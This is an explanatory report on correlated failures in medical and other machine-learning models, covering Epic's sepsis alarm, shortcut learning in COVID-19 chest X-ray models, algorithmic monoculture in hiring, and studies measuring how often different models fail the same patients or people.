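Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the version without local retraining on 31,951 stays at three Massachusetts hospitals. Using each patient's highest score, they found an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. When they evaluated the scores hour by hour, as staff would see them, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

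Many hospitals mute the alarm for some hours after it goes off, which Wong and colleagues recommend to reduce the number of alerts. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting it for eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.53. They suspect that early false alarms silenced later, correct ones for the same patients.

Version 2's scores may also still depend partly on clinicians' suspicions. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues found that its AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate order.

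There is some evidence that Epic's alarm helps patients. According to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review, Epic answered criticism of version 1 by pointing to published benefits at other organisations. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* compared deaths at one health system after it switched on an Epic sepsis model in August 2024 with the number expected without it. Mortality was 1.21% instead of the expected 1.82%, and antibiotic use was also lower. That fall of a third looks too large for the alarm alone to explain, because sepsis contributes to about a third of hospital deaths and the alarm would have had to prevent nearly all of them. The study was not randomised, so other changes at the hospitals may account for much of the difference.

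By August 2025, 95 health-care organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organisations still had version 1. The tests of version 2 described here all used patients from 2023 to 2025, when no new disease was filling hospitals. Dutta and colleagues saw no decline in accuracy between March and August 2024, but that result is of little use in predicting how the model would perform in another sudden epidemic. Retraining could help eventually, but it requires records of patients with the new disease, and hospitals have almost none when an epidemic begins.

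## COVID-19 image models trained on the same flawed data

The hospitals with Epic's sepsis alarm all ran one company's formula, whereas in 2020 research teams around the world built their own models to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays and CT scans. Many of these models still had the same flaw because the teams had trained them on the same few public image collections. In those collections, patients with and without COVID-19 came from different places, so a model could score well just by telling the places apart.

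This is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on something that accompanies the right answer in the training data but has no causal connection to it. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) gives hospital-specific markers and differences in image resolution as examples. A shortcut often stops working after a dataset shift, such as when the model is used at another hospital.

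### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

More than a year before the pandemic, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) described the problem in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. The share showing pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in Indiana. A neural network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two systems, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

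The figure of 0.931 was misleading even without the test in Indiana. When Zech and colleagues scored the same network on each hospital's images separately, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. It did better on the combined images because the hospital alone was a strong clue to the diagnosis. About 92% of the test images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. Zech and colleagues got an AUC of 0.861 just by ranking every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia than any NIH image.

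A network can use this clue only if it can recognise the hospital. A second network identified the hospital correctly for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. It relied partly on the metal tokens that technicians place in a corner of the X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side. Covering the tokens would probably not have helped much, since nearly three-quarters of the regions in a typical NIH image were each enough to identify the source. Scanners, image processing and file compression may all leave traces. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's ward X-rays from its emergency department's without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. A model built for one hospital can therefore learn a similar shortcut.

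To test whether networks used a patient's hospital to predict pneumonia, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients each, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the two hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
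|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network trained on equal rates did about as well in Indiana as at the two original hospitals. As the rates moved apart, the networks looked better at the original hospitals but did worse in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so the figures in the last column are uncertain, but the pattern holds in both directions. As *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* points out, no single hospital could have reliably found this by testing on its own images.

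### Markers and shoulders in place of lungs

Mount Sinai and the NIH each had patients with and without pneumonia, but in several of the collections that researchers used for COVID-19, every infected patient came from one source and every uninfected patient from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) called this nearly the worst case, because any systematic difference between the sources then matches the diagnosis perfectly.

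They built a network the same way as several high-scoring published models. Their COVID-19 images were 408 X-rays from 262 patients, taken from a GitHub collection of images from journal figures and other online sources. For comparison, they used about 112,000 NIH X-rays from before the pandemic. The network did very well on new images from the same two sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

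DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the features the network used. Maps of the most influential parts of each image often highlighted the left and right markers, the edges of the picture, and arrows that appeared only in the GitHub collection. To check this, they swapped markers between images. Adding a marker typical of the COVID-19 images raised the network's estimate of the chance that a patient was infected, and did so more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top of the picture also raised the estimate, because the two sources had positioned patients differently.

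The network had probably learned something about the disease too. When DeGrave and colleagues trained another kind of network to make uninfected patients' X-rays resemble the COVID-19 ones, it changed the lungs roughly as a radiologist would expect, as well as the markers. But they concluded that signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their classifiers' performance. Half of that performance had disappeared on the Spanish images, and some of the rest could have come from shortcuts that worked on both sets of images, such as the patient's position. External validation can therefore miss a shortcut if the new hospital's images contain it too.

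CT models had similar problems. *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) cites a model whose accuracy fell from 87.68% to 56.16% when tested on another dataset.

### How separate teams ended up with the same flaw

In early 2020 few hospitals had many COVID-19 images, and fewer had published them, so researchers in a hurry to help turned to public collections. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020) describes the flaws in these collections. Many of the collections accepted images from anyone, with no assurance that the patient had COVID-19. Images from journals probably showed unusually severe or interesting cases.

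People then merged these collections and redistributed them under new names, producing what Roberts and colleagues call "Frankenstein" datasets. One such dataset combined several others, one of which already contained another. A team could train on one collection and test on a second without realising that they overlapped. One study reported an external validation on a dataset that included the model's training images.

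The collections also needed images of patients without COVID-19. In a draft of their review covering 61 studies, Roberts and colleagues found that 16 had used the same set of pneumonia X-rays for comparison, usually without mentioning that all the patients in it were children aged one to five. The patients with COVID-19 were adults, so a model could appear to detect the disease by telling adults from children. In a hospital for adults, such a model would tend to report COVID-19 in everyone with pneumonia. Two hospitals that had bought such models from different teams would make the same mistake.

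Roberts and colleagues also cite an experiment in which researchers removed the lungs from the X-rays. A model could still identify which collection an image came from with an AUC of at least 0.92, and "diagnose" COVID-19 with an AUC of 0.68.

More careful testing would have exposed many of these problems, but teams were publishing in a hurry. In 47 of the 61 studies, researchers tested their model only on data from the source they had used to build it. Roberts and colleagues recommend running the model on X-rays from before the pandemic as a simple check. None of those patients can have COVID-19, so every positive result is a false alarm.

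The final version of the review covered papers from January to early October 2020. The search found 2,212 papers, of which 415 remained after initial screening and 62 after a quality check. Roberts and colleagues judged that none of the models in those 62 studies had potential clinical use.

A second group, Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, reached a similar verdict on a wider range of models, including some that used blood tests or symptoms. They updated their review, *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (BMJ, 2020), as new studies appeared. By 7 April 2020 they had found 34 models for diagnosing COVID-19 from images. By July they had found 75, among 232 models of all kinds, and they rated 226 of the 232 at high risk of bias and the other six at unclear risk. Several studies had used open collections on GitHub or Kaggle, a site for sharing datasets, often without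 giving the version, so the reviewers could not tell how much the data overlapped. The ratings mean that the reported accuracy was probably too high, but they don't show that every model had learned a shortcut.

The choice of network probably mattered less than the data. DeGrave and colleagues also trained two simpler models, which lost just as much performance on outside images. This suggests that teams with different designs could have had the same problem, but a similar drop in AUC does not prove that the models would fail on the same patients. Laboratory experiments on shared training data test that more directly.

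Better collections could avoid at least some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that were each trained to detect one kind of difference between images, such as sharpness or contrast. The networks detected differences in both sharpness and contrast between infected and uninfected patients in COVIDx, a popular public dataset, but detected neither in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. One of the three came from BIMCV, a Spanish image bank. DeGrave and colleagues had also used infected patients from BIMCV, but they took the uninfected ones from another Spanish collection, and their network did badly on outside images. Combining two carefully made collections can still produce a flawed dataset if all the infected patients come from one of them and all the uninfected patients from the other.

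Once researchers have combined data in this way, a different training method cannot easily fix the problem. A common technique trains a model to ignore where an image came from, but if the source matches the diagnosis perfectly, a model that ignores the source cannot tell infected patients from uninfected ones. Researchers need images of both groups from the same hospitals, and these hardly exist in the first weeks of an epidemic. In ordinary times, they can wait for such data or use records from their own hospitals. The emergency gave them a reason to start at once with the few images that everyone else was using.

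### How far the models reached patients

These were mainly failures of research, and none of the studies describes a patient harmed by such a model. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where DeGrave worked, said that shortcuts could cause diagnostic errors if hospitals deployed the models. Roberts and Wynants assessed papers rather than hospital use, so they cannot rule out that some clinicians tried one. By July 2020, developers had released 72 of the 208 new models in the BMJ review in a form that doctors could use, such as a web calculator, although that count includes models that did not use images.

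Doctors also had a better test in PCR, which detects the virus's genetic material in a patient's sample and was the standard way to confirm COVID-19. According to *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*, two European radiology societies strongly advised against using chest X-rays as the first means of diagnosis. PCR became widely available after the summer of 2020, and Wynants and colleagues then stopped reviewing diagnostic models. A PCR test does not depend on an X-ray's markers or the patient's position, so it could reveal an image model's mistakes. Image models would have been most useful in the first months, when PCR tests were scarce, but the training data were also worst then.

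### Shortcuts in imaging foundation models

Foundation models for medical images train on far more data than the COVID-19 models of 2020, but they can still learn shortcuts. In a well-known example, a model detects pneumothorax (collapsed lung) by relying on the chest drain, a tube doctors often insert to treat it. Such a model will do well on patients who have already had treatment but may miss those who have just arrived.

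*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which six models that link images with text all did better on X-rays with drains than on those without. One of the six was MedCLIP, whose pretraining data include COVID-19 images. Pedersen and colleagues kept MedCLIP's image network fixed and trained simple classifiers on its internal features. The AUC for pneumothorax was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a much smaller gap than that between the 0.940 and 0.770 they cite for an older network. Changes in confidence between layers suggested that the classifiers were using drains, but the evidence is weak. Of five images that the researchers checked by eye, three had drains that were missing from the data's labels.

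A more direct test is to change an image and see how the model's predictions change. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a program that adds signs of one disease to a normal chest X-ray. In every diagnostic model tested, adding one disease changed the predictions for all the others. Among the foundation models, the effect was strong in ELIXR-B and smaller in Ark+, although adding a lung mass still raised Ark+'s predictions for every other condition. The editing program may have caused some of this effect. Both models tended to predict fluid in the lungs whatever disease the program had added, as they would if it had also added something that looked like fluid.

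In *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026) recovered information about an image's source from the features of chest X-ray foundation models, but they identified sources only by folder names and similar labels, not by confirmed hospital. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) cautions that a model can contain such information without relying on it for a diagnosis.

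That review also describes a promising fix for UNI, a foundation model for tissue slides. Originally, a classifier could identify the hospital from UNI's features with an AUC of 0.948. Additional training reduced this to 0.579, close to chance, while the AUC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. A developer could therefore remove much of an inherited shortcut without retraining the whole base model. But this works only if hospital and disease can be separated in the data, which was not possible in many of the COVID-19 collections.

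## Do models built on the same base fail the same people?

The studies of COVID-19 image models did not establish whether separate models fail on the same patients. Researchers have tested this more directly by building groups of models with shared training data or a shared base, then counting the people whom every model gets wrong. Sharing data usually raised that number, while sharing a base model had mixed effects that depended on how the researchers adapted it. An earlier theoretical study of hiring suggested that a shared model can make results worse even when it is more accurate than what it replaces.

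### How a better ranking can leave both firms worse off

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) considered two firms that each hire one person from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use a ranking from an outside vendor. The vendor's ranking is more accurate than either firm's own, but both firms get the same list if they both use it. The firms hire in random order, and the second takes the highest applicant on its list who is still available.

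In an example with invented numbers, two of three applicants are equally good and the third is bad. The vendor's ranking puts the bad applicant first 5% of the time, second 50% and last 45%. A firm's own ranking puts the bad applicant first 20% of the time, second 40% and last 40%. A firm hiring alone should use the vendor's ranking, since it would then make a bad hire 5% of the time instead of 20%.

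If both firms use the vendor, the firm that goes first makes a bad hire 5% of the time. The firm that goes second makes one whenever the bad applicant is second on the list, which is 50% of the time. Each firm is equally likely to go first, so each makes a bad hire 27.5% of the time on average.

If both firms use their own rankings, the first makes a bad hire 20% of the time. In the other 80% of cases, the second firm has one good and one bad applicant left. Its ranking puts the bad one higher 40% of the time, so it makes a bad hire in 32% of all cases. The average for the two firms is 26%, which is better than with the vendor.

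The vendor's typical mistake is to rank the bad applicant second. This does no harm to a firm hiring alone. When two firms compete, the one that hires second always loses its first choice if they use the same list, but often still gets it if their lists differ.

The firms can't easily avoid this outcome, because using the vendor is better for each of them whatever the other does:

| A firm's chance of a bad hire | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the vendor |
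|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 26% | 29% |
| Firm uses the vendor | 14.5% | 27.5% |

Kleinberg and Raghavan studied two firms that hire in turn from the same applicants. They proved that, at any level of human accuracy, there can be a more accurate algorithm that each firm does better by using, even though the firms would hire better applicants overall if both relied on separate human evaluators. The result holds if two conditions are met. When two independent rankings disagree about the best applicant, the top choice on either list must still be better on average than the second choice on that list. The firm hiring second must also do better when its rival uses a less accurate ranking.

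The losses in these examples are small. In one case with three applicants, the firms did about 4% worse with the shared ranking. In another with three firms, the average value of a hire was 0.551 with a shared ranking and 0.552 with separate ones. Firms do better with a shared ranking if it is much more accurate than the separate ones. With some kinds of ranking error, shared and separate rankings of equal accuracy give equally good results.

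Later work on hiring is also fairly reassuring. In a related model, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) shows that results can improve drastically if firms take account of one another when choosing whom to interview, instead of all pursuing the highest-scoring applicants.

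Most of this does not apply to diagnosis, because hospitals do not compete for correct diagnoses. A hospital that sees only its own patients gains from a more accurate model whatever other hospitals use. But the argument does apply to second opinions, because a patient who goes to a second hospital needs it to make different mistakes from the first, just as the firm hiring second needs a different list. The incentive also applies, since each hospital has reason to choose the model that makes the fewest errors on its own patients, even if that makes a second opinion elsewhere less useful.

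The hiring model also fits better when hospitals rank patients for something scarce, such as intensive-care beds during an epidemic. If a shared model wrongly ranks a patient low, that patient could miss out at every hospital. However, Kleinberg and Raghavan measured the loss to the firms, and patients correspond to the applicants.

### Measuring outcome homogenisation

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) looked at the problem from the applicants' side. Kleinberg and Raghavan had defined monoculture as the use of exactly the same algorithm, and the paper widened that definition to include systems that share only some components. Creel told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) that this weaker form is more typical.

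Their measure of outcome homogenisation compares how many people every model fails with how many it would be if the failures were independent:

H = (share of people whom every model fails) ÷ (product of the models' failure rates)

H is 1 if the models all fail the same person as often as expected by chance, above 1 if they do so more often, and 0 if they never do.

Suppose two models are both wrong about Alice and Bob and right about Angelique and Bernardo. Both models fail the same half of the people, twice the quarter (0.5 × 0.5) expected if their errors were independent, so H is 2. If Alice and Angelique are in one group and Bob and Bernardo are in another, each model is wrong about half of each group. The groups' failure rates are equal, and H calculated from those rates is 1. An audit that compares only groups can therefore miss individuals whom the models repeatedly fail.

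For two models with the same error rate p and error correlation r, the earlier formula for the double-fault rate gives:

H = 1 + r(1 − p)/p

With r at 0.5, H is 5.5 when each model is wrong about 10% of people and 50.5 when each is wrong about 1%. But in the more accurate pair, both models fail the same person in only about 5 cases per 1,000, compared with 55 in the other pair. A high H does not necessarily mean that many people are affected, so a health service would need to know both H and how many people both models fail.

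H can also be above 1 when the models share nothing. In the earlier example of two separate readers who both found half the patients harder to diagnose, H would be 1.64. Jo also warns that a researcher with only a few models to compare may make the opposite mistake, attributing all of their agreement to hard cases and overlooking a real common cause. The best evidence comes from experiments that change what the models share while keeping the people and the tasks the same.

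### Experiments with shared training data

Bommasani and colleagues ran such experiments on three datasets: 1,000 German credit contracts, records of 21,790 US law students, and US census data on 3.6 million people. They trained a separate model for each of several questions about the same people. For the census data, the questions were whether a person had a job, whether they had health insurance, and how their income compared with the poverty line.

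In one arrangement, all the models learned from the same sample of people. In the other, each learned from a different sample of the same size from the same population. The researchers repeated this with four types of model, from logistic regression to small neural networks, and averaged 25 runs for each sample size.

The models' error rates were nearly the same in both arrangements, but the models that shared data generally failed more of the same people. Checking only each model's accuracy would not have revealed this difference. Some settings showed no difference or the reverse, partly because so few people were failed by every model that the results were unstable. Homogenisation also varied widely between datasets, so these experiments are better evidence that sharing data increases homogenisation than of how much it does so in general.

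In the census data, H was close to 1 for racial groups but higher for individuals. As in the example of Alice and Bob, the models failed some of the same people, which a comparison by race would not reveal.

Two hospitals' models would probably overlap more in their errors than these did, because they would be answering the same question about a patient. But hospitals that train on their own records use data from different populations, which should make their models' errors less alike than those of models trained on two samples from one population. Separate samples would not have solved the problem with the COVID-19 images, because splitting a flawed collection leaves the same flaw in both halves.

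### Experiments with a shared base model

Bommasani and colleagues expected models to fail more of the same people if they also shared a foundation model, and most of all if developers changed that model little during adaptation. They tested this on photographs of celebrities, with one model detecting earrings and another detecting necklaces. They built each pair of models in three ways:

- training both models from scratch on the celebrity photographs;
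- fine-tuning CLIP, a foundation model that OpenAI trained on images and text from the web, which changes all of its internal settings (its parameters);
- leaving CLIP unchanged and training only a simple classifier on its output, a method called linear probing.

The models trained from scratch had the most homogeneous errors, although they shared no base. Linear probing came next, and fine-tuning produced the least homogeneous errors. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the models trained from scratch learned peculiarities of the celebrity photographs, while CLIP's much broader training kept the others from doing so. If so, models that share a base can have less similar errors than models trained from scratch on the same small dataset. In medicine, developers often have only the same small dataset to train on, as they did in early 2020.

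A second experiment used RoBERTa, a language model, for four tasks, including classifying film reviews and detecting hate speech. Linear probing again gave the most homogeneous errors. Fine-tuning and a lighter method called BitFit gave less homogeneous errors, at about the same level as each other, even though fine-tuning changes all of the base model's parameters and BitFit changes only 0.08%. Changing a few of the right parameters may therefore reduce the overlap as much as retraining them all. Because the four tasks used unrelated texts, the researchers could compare errors only between texts that mentioned men, women or neither, not for individuals.

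Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, looked at the same problem for insurers, who could face many claims at once if their customers' models failed together. They adapted each of eight base image models to four tasks: recognising everyday objects, satellite views, clothing and handwritten digits. For each task, they trained a small extra layer on 2,000 images and tested the result on 500. They did the same with eight language models and four text tasks, using 300 training examples for each possible answer.

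Bases that did well on one image task tended to do well on the others. For example, two versions of the VGG network had lower error rates than two versions of ResNet on all four tasks. The link was also clear for three text tasks on judging sentiment or emotion, but weaker for sorting news articles by topic.

This shows that the quality of a base model affects the systems built on it, but not that those systems fail on the same cases. Two hospitals' models could both have a 10% error rate because of a mediocre base and still misdiagnose different patients. Li and colleagues also correlated average error rates across only eight bases, so even a correlation of 0.7, which they count as strong, would be barely distinguishable from chance.

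Li and colleagues compared errors case by case for models trained on the same data. On house prices, the errors of three different statistical methods had correlations above 0.7. On photographs, the errors of two networks of the same type were strongly correlated with each other, but only weakly with those of other types of model. The errors of eight language models with different bases were more widely correlated after fine-tuning on the same financial news. This is more evidence that shared data matters, and that using different designs only sometimes reduces the correlation.

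None of these experiments used medical data, but a study of medical images by Choi, Kim and colleagues found that systems with a common base shared more failures. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also found that models from the same company made more similar errors than models from different companies.

### Uneven performance in chest X-ray models

A flaw in a medical base model could disadvantage the same groups of patients wherever hospitals use it. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) tested a Google model whose pretraining included more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States. Outside researchers could send images to the model and receive its features, the numbers it computes from an image, but Google did not let them change the model.

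Glocker and colleagues trained three classifiers of increasing complexity on those features, using X-rays from CheXpert, a public US collection. They compared them with an ordinary neural network fine-tuned on the same X-rays. The full dataset had 127,118 images of 42,884 patients. The researchers adjusted the test set for differences in age, race and how common each disease was.

Each model's score was its sensitivity minus its false-positive rate, so a perfect model would score 1 and a useless one 0. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), the foundation model's classifiers scored 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients than their average across all groups. They scored 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women at recognising that an X-ray showed no disease. If the average score for pleural effusion were 0.60, a drop of 11% would mean about seven more missed cases per 100 patients with the condition,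 assuming the false-positive rate stayed the same.

The narrow ranges suggest that the problem came largely from the features, since making the classifier more complex hardly changed it. The features also differed more between groups than the ordinary network's did. Along the main directions in which the features varied, 10 of 12 comparisons by sex and race showed significant differences, compared with 4 of 12 for the ordinary network.

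The ordinary network also did better overall, but the researchers could adjust all of it to the CheXpert images, whereas they had to use the foundation model as it was. Some of the difference may therefore come from leaving the base unchanged, which also gave more homogeneous errors than fine-tuning in the celebrity experiment. Glocker told Imaging Technology News (*Study highlights risk of using foundation models in medical imaging AI*, 2023) that such models need to be fully accessible, and that a larger dataset does not guarantee a fairer model.

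In *Foundation Models Fail to Close Fairness Gaps in Medical AI*, Khosravi, Khosravi and colleagues compared two medical foundation models with an ordinary neural network on 243,331 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, another US collection. They measured how often each model reported no disease in patients who had some. The table shows how much higher that rate was for Black patients than for white patients when the models were trained on each of two sets of labels. The original labels were extracted from radiologists' reports by fixed rules, and the new ones by a language model.

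| Model | Gap with original labels | Gap with new labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 7.1 points | 5.4 points |
| RadDino | 8.5 points | 6.8 points |
| Google's CXR Foundation | 6.6 points | 5.4 points |

Medical pretraining neither removed the gap nor clearly widened it. The original gaps for both foundation models fall within the ordinary network's margin of error, 5.5 to 8.8 points. The new labels reduced the gap by about a fifth in all three models, so part of the problem lay in their shared data and not in any one base. The better labels may have improved the models, the measurement of their errors, or both.

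Which patients a model fails also depends on the threshold a hospital chooses. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) argues that these differences arise when hospitals apply one threshold to everyone. It cites studies in which a model ranked patients about equally well within each racial group, but its error rates differed between groups at a shared threshold. A hospital could change its threshold without changing the base model. But the paper cites other research in which models corrected to be fair on their original data were not consistently fair on new data, so a correction made at one hospital might not work at another.

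Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, tested how much depends on adaptation. They kept RadDino unchanged and added three classifiers: a simple one, one with an extra layer, and a much larger one that combined information from several of RadDino's layers. The largest was the most accurate for all eight labels. For pneumonia, the AUC rose from 0.791 with the simple classifier to 0.812 with the extra layer and 0.855 with the largest.

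The gaps between groups followed a different pattern. Compared with the simple classifier, the largest one had smaller racial gaps for lung lesions but consistently larger ones for pneumonia. Two hospitals that adapt the same base differently could therefore disadvantage different groups. However, Gupta and colleagues measured only the AUC, so they would have missed any gaps that appear only at a particular threshold.

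They also tested how easily a classifier could identify a patient's race from the information it used. Race was harder to identify when they built the largest classifier from RadDino's early layers rather than its later ones, but that classifier had some of the largest gaps in performance. Removing unwanted information from a base model, as researchers did with the hospital signal in UNI, may therefore not be enough to make its diagnoses equally good for everyone. A hospital has to measure errors directly in each group, for each disease and after each adaptation.

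### Training models to make different mistakes

Developers with only one dataset can still try to build models that fail on different people. *Monoculture Robust Learning* works out mathematically when this is possible. It distinguishes errors caused by chance during training from those caused by gaps in the data.

Training often involves random choices, such as a network's starting values. If an unlucky choice causes an error, training again with new random choices may correct it. Suppose one training run in five produces a model that misdiagnoses a particular patient. Three models from independent runs on the same data would then all misdiagnose that patient 0.8% of the time. The paper proves a similar result for training methods that usually produce the same model from different samples when the random choices stay the same. These methods need not increase monoculture, because different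 random choices can still give different models.

Retraining a model on the same dataset does not help a patient if the dataset includes nobody like them. Suppose a rare form of a disease affects one patient in 1,000. A random sample of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of including nobody with it, and then every model trained on that sample is likely to miss it. With 5,000 records, the chance falls to 0.7%. If five hospitals each trained a model on a different 1,000 records, the chance that none of the five samples included a case would also be 0.7%. But a patient would benefit only if they went to a hospital whose sample included one, so pooling the records may be better for patients who get a single opinion.

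The theorems cover simple yes-or-no classification and do not deal with errors that all the models inherit from a common base. They also assume that future patients come from the same population as the training data, which is often untrue in medicine. *Fair Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Queiroz, Carlos and colleagues, 2025) reviews the large public collections available for training. The five largest chest X-ray collections it covers have about 908,000 images, 78% of them from the United States, and it reports a notable lack of large medical imaging datasets from Africa. Taking different samples from these collections cannot add patients who are missing from all of them, such as those with a new disease.

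## Do models from different companies make the same mistakes?

In most tests so far, models from different companies have failed on the same cases much more often than chance would predict, though not on all the same cases. This matters to a health service deciding whether to buy from several companies. If its hospitals use different models, a flaw in one model reaches only some patients, and a second model might also catch what the first missed. Neither benefit is worth much if the models all fail on the same patients.

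### Counting the people whom every system fails

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) records results in a "failure matrix", with a row for each person and a column for each system. An entry is 1 if the system was wrong about that person and 0 if it was right. A column's average is that system's error rate, the figure developers usually publish. A row with a 1 in every column is a systemic failure.

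Suppose three systems, A, B and C, each examine the same ten patients and misdiagnose two of them. The entries below are in the order A, B, C.

| Patient | If the systems miss the same patients | If they miss different patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 5 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 6 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
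| 7 to 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Three systems that each misdiagnose two of ten patients have the same 20% error rate whether they miss the same patients or different ones. If they all miss the same two, those patients get a wrong diagnosis from all three systems. If each misses a different two, six patients get a wrong diagnosis from one system, but either of the other systems would diagnose them correctly. If the systems failed independently, all three would fail the same person 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2).

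### Rival commercial systems

Toups and colleagues applied this method to an earlier audit of commercial systems from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Baidu and Face++. The audit tested three competing systems on each of three tasks: judging whether a text is positive or negative, recognising the emotion on a face, and identifying spoken commands. It used 11 datasets in all and repeated the tests every year from 2020 to 2022.

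In all 11 datasets, the three systems failed on the same cases more often than independent systems would. Four of the datasets give an idea of the range:

| Dataset | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Facial emotions | 15.6%, 31.6%, 32.3% | 1.6% | 6.6% |
| Film reviews | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 1.4% | 4.3% |
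| Chinese takeaway reviews | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

The share of cases that all three systems got wrong was often about half the best system's error rate, so when the best system was wrong, at least one of the others was right about half the time.

When the most accurate system failed someone, the chance that all three had failed rose by an average of 37 percentage points, compared with about 16 points when the least accurate system failed someone. This is partly because the best system makes the fewest errors, so the cases that all three get wrong make up a larger share of its errors. A second model will therefore correct a smaller share of mistakes at a hospital that already has the best model than at one with a less accurate model.

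Improvements to individual systems did little for the people whom every system failed. Toups and colleagues looked at every instance in which a system's accuracy rose by at least half a percentage point in a year. Cases that both rival systems also got wrong made up 27% of the errors the system could have corrected, but only 10% of the errors it did correct.

Amazon's system, for example, reduced its error rate on the takeaway reviews by 2.5 percentage points between 2020 and 2021. It corrected its answers on 78 reviews that both rivals had got wrong, but began to fail on 78 others that both rivals got wrong, so the number of systemic failures stayed the same. Suppliers can therefore all truthfully report a better product without reducing the number of people whom every product fails.

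### A test on skin lesions

Toups and colleagues also compared two well-known models, ModelDerm and DeepDerm, with two board-certified dermatologists on 656 photographs of skin lesions. Biopsies had established whether each lesion was cancerous.

On the darkest skin, the share of images that both models got wrong was 8.2 percentage points higher than if they had failed independently. On the lightest skin, it was 1.5 points lower. With roughly 200 images in each group, that is about 17 extra joint failures on the darkest skin and three fewer on the lightest, and a difference of three could easily be chance. Earlier research had found that models were less accurate on dark skin. These results suggest that patients with dark skin would also have gained less from a second model.

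The dermatologists' results were even more alike than the models', with no significant difference by skin tone. Both dermatologists were wrong on 155 images, both were right on 356, and they disagreed on the other 145, so their average error rate was about 35%. Two readers with that average whose errors were independent would both have been wrong on at most 12% of the images, but the dermatologists were both wrong on 24%. Their error correlation was about 0.5, which is the middle row of the earlier table on second opinions.

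The two dermatologists' results illustrate that second opinions from doctors are not independent either, although two people looking only at photographs are a very small sample. Using two different models instead of two doctors therefore would not necessarily make second opinions less useful. Replacing thousands of doctors with one model is different, because copies of one model have far more in common than two doctors do.

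### Are some cases simply hard?

Some of this overlap may come from cases that are hard for everyone, like the hard patients in the earlier two-reader example. Toups and colleagues tested this explanation with a simple mathematical model. It divides the cases into a hard group, which makes up a share α of the total, and an easy group. If a system's overall error rate is f, then:

error rate on hard cases = (1 + Δ) × f

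error rate on easy cases = (1 − αΔ/(1 − α)) × f

The number Δ sets how much harder the hard cases are, and the second formula keeps the overall error rate at f. Within each group, the systems fail independently.

Suppose f is 10%, a quarter of the cases are hard and Δ is 2.5. Each system gets 35% of the hard cases wrong and 1.7% of the easy ones. All three systems fail on about 1.1% of cases (0.25 × 0.35³, plus a negligible amount from the easy group). If all cases were equally hard, the figure would be 0.1%. Differences in difficulty alone can therefore make joint failures about ten times as common.

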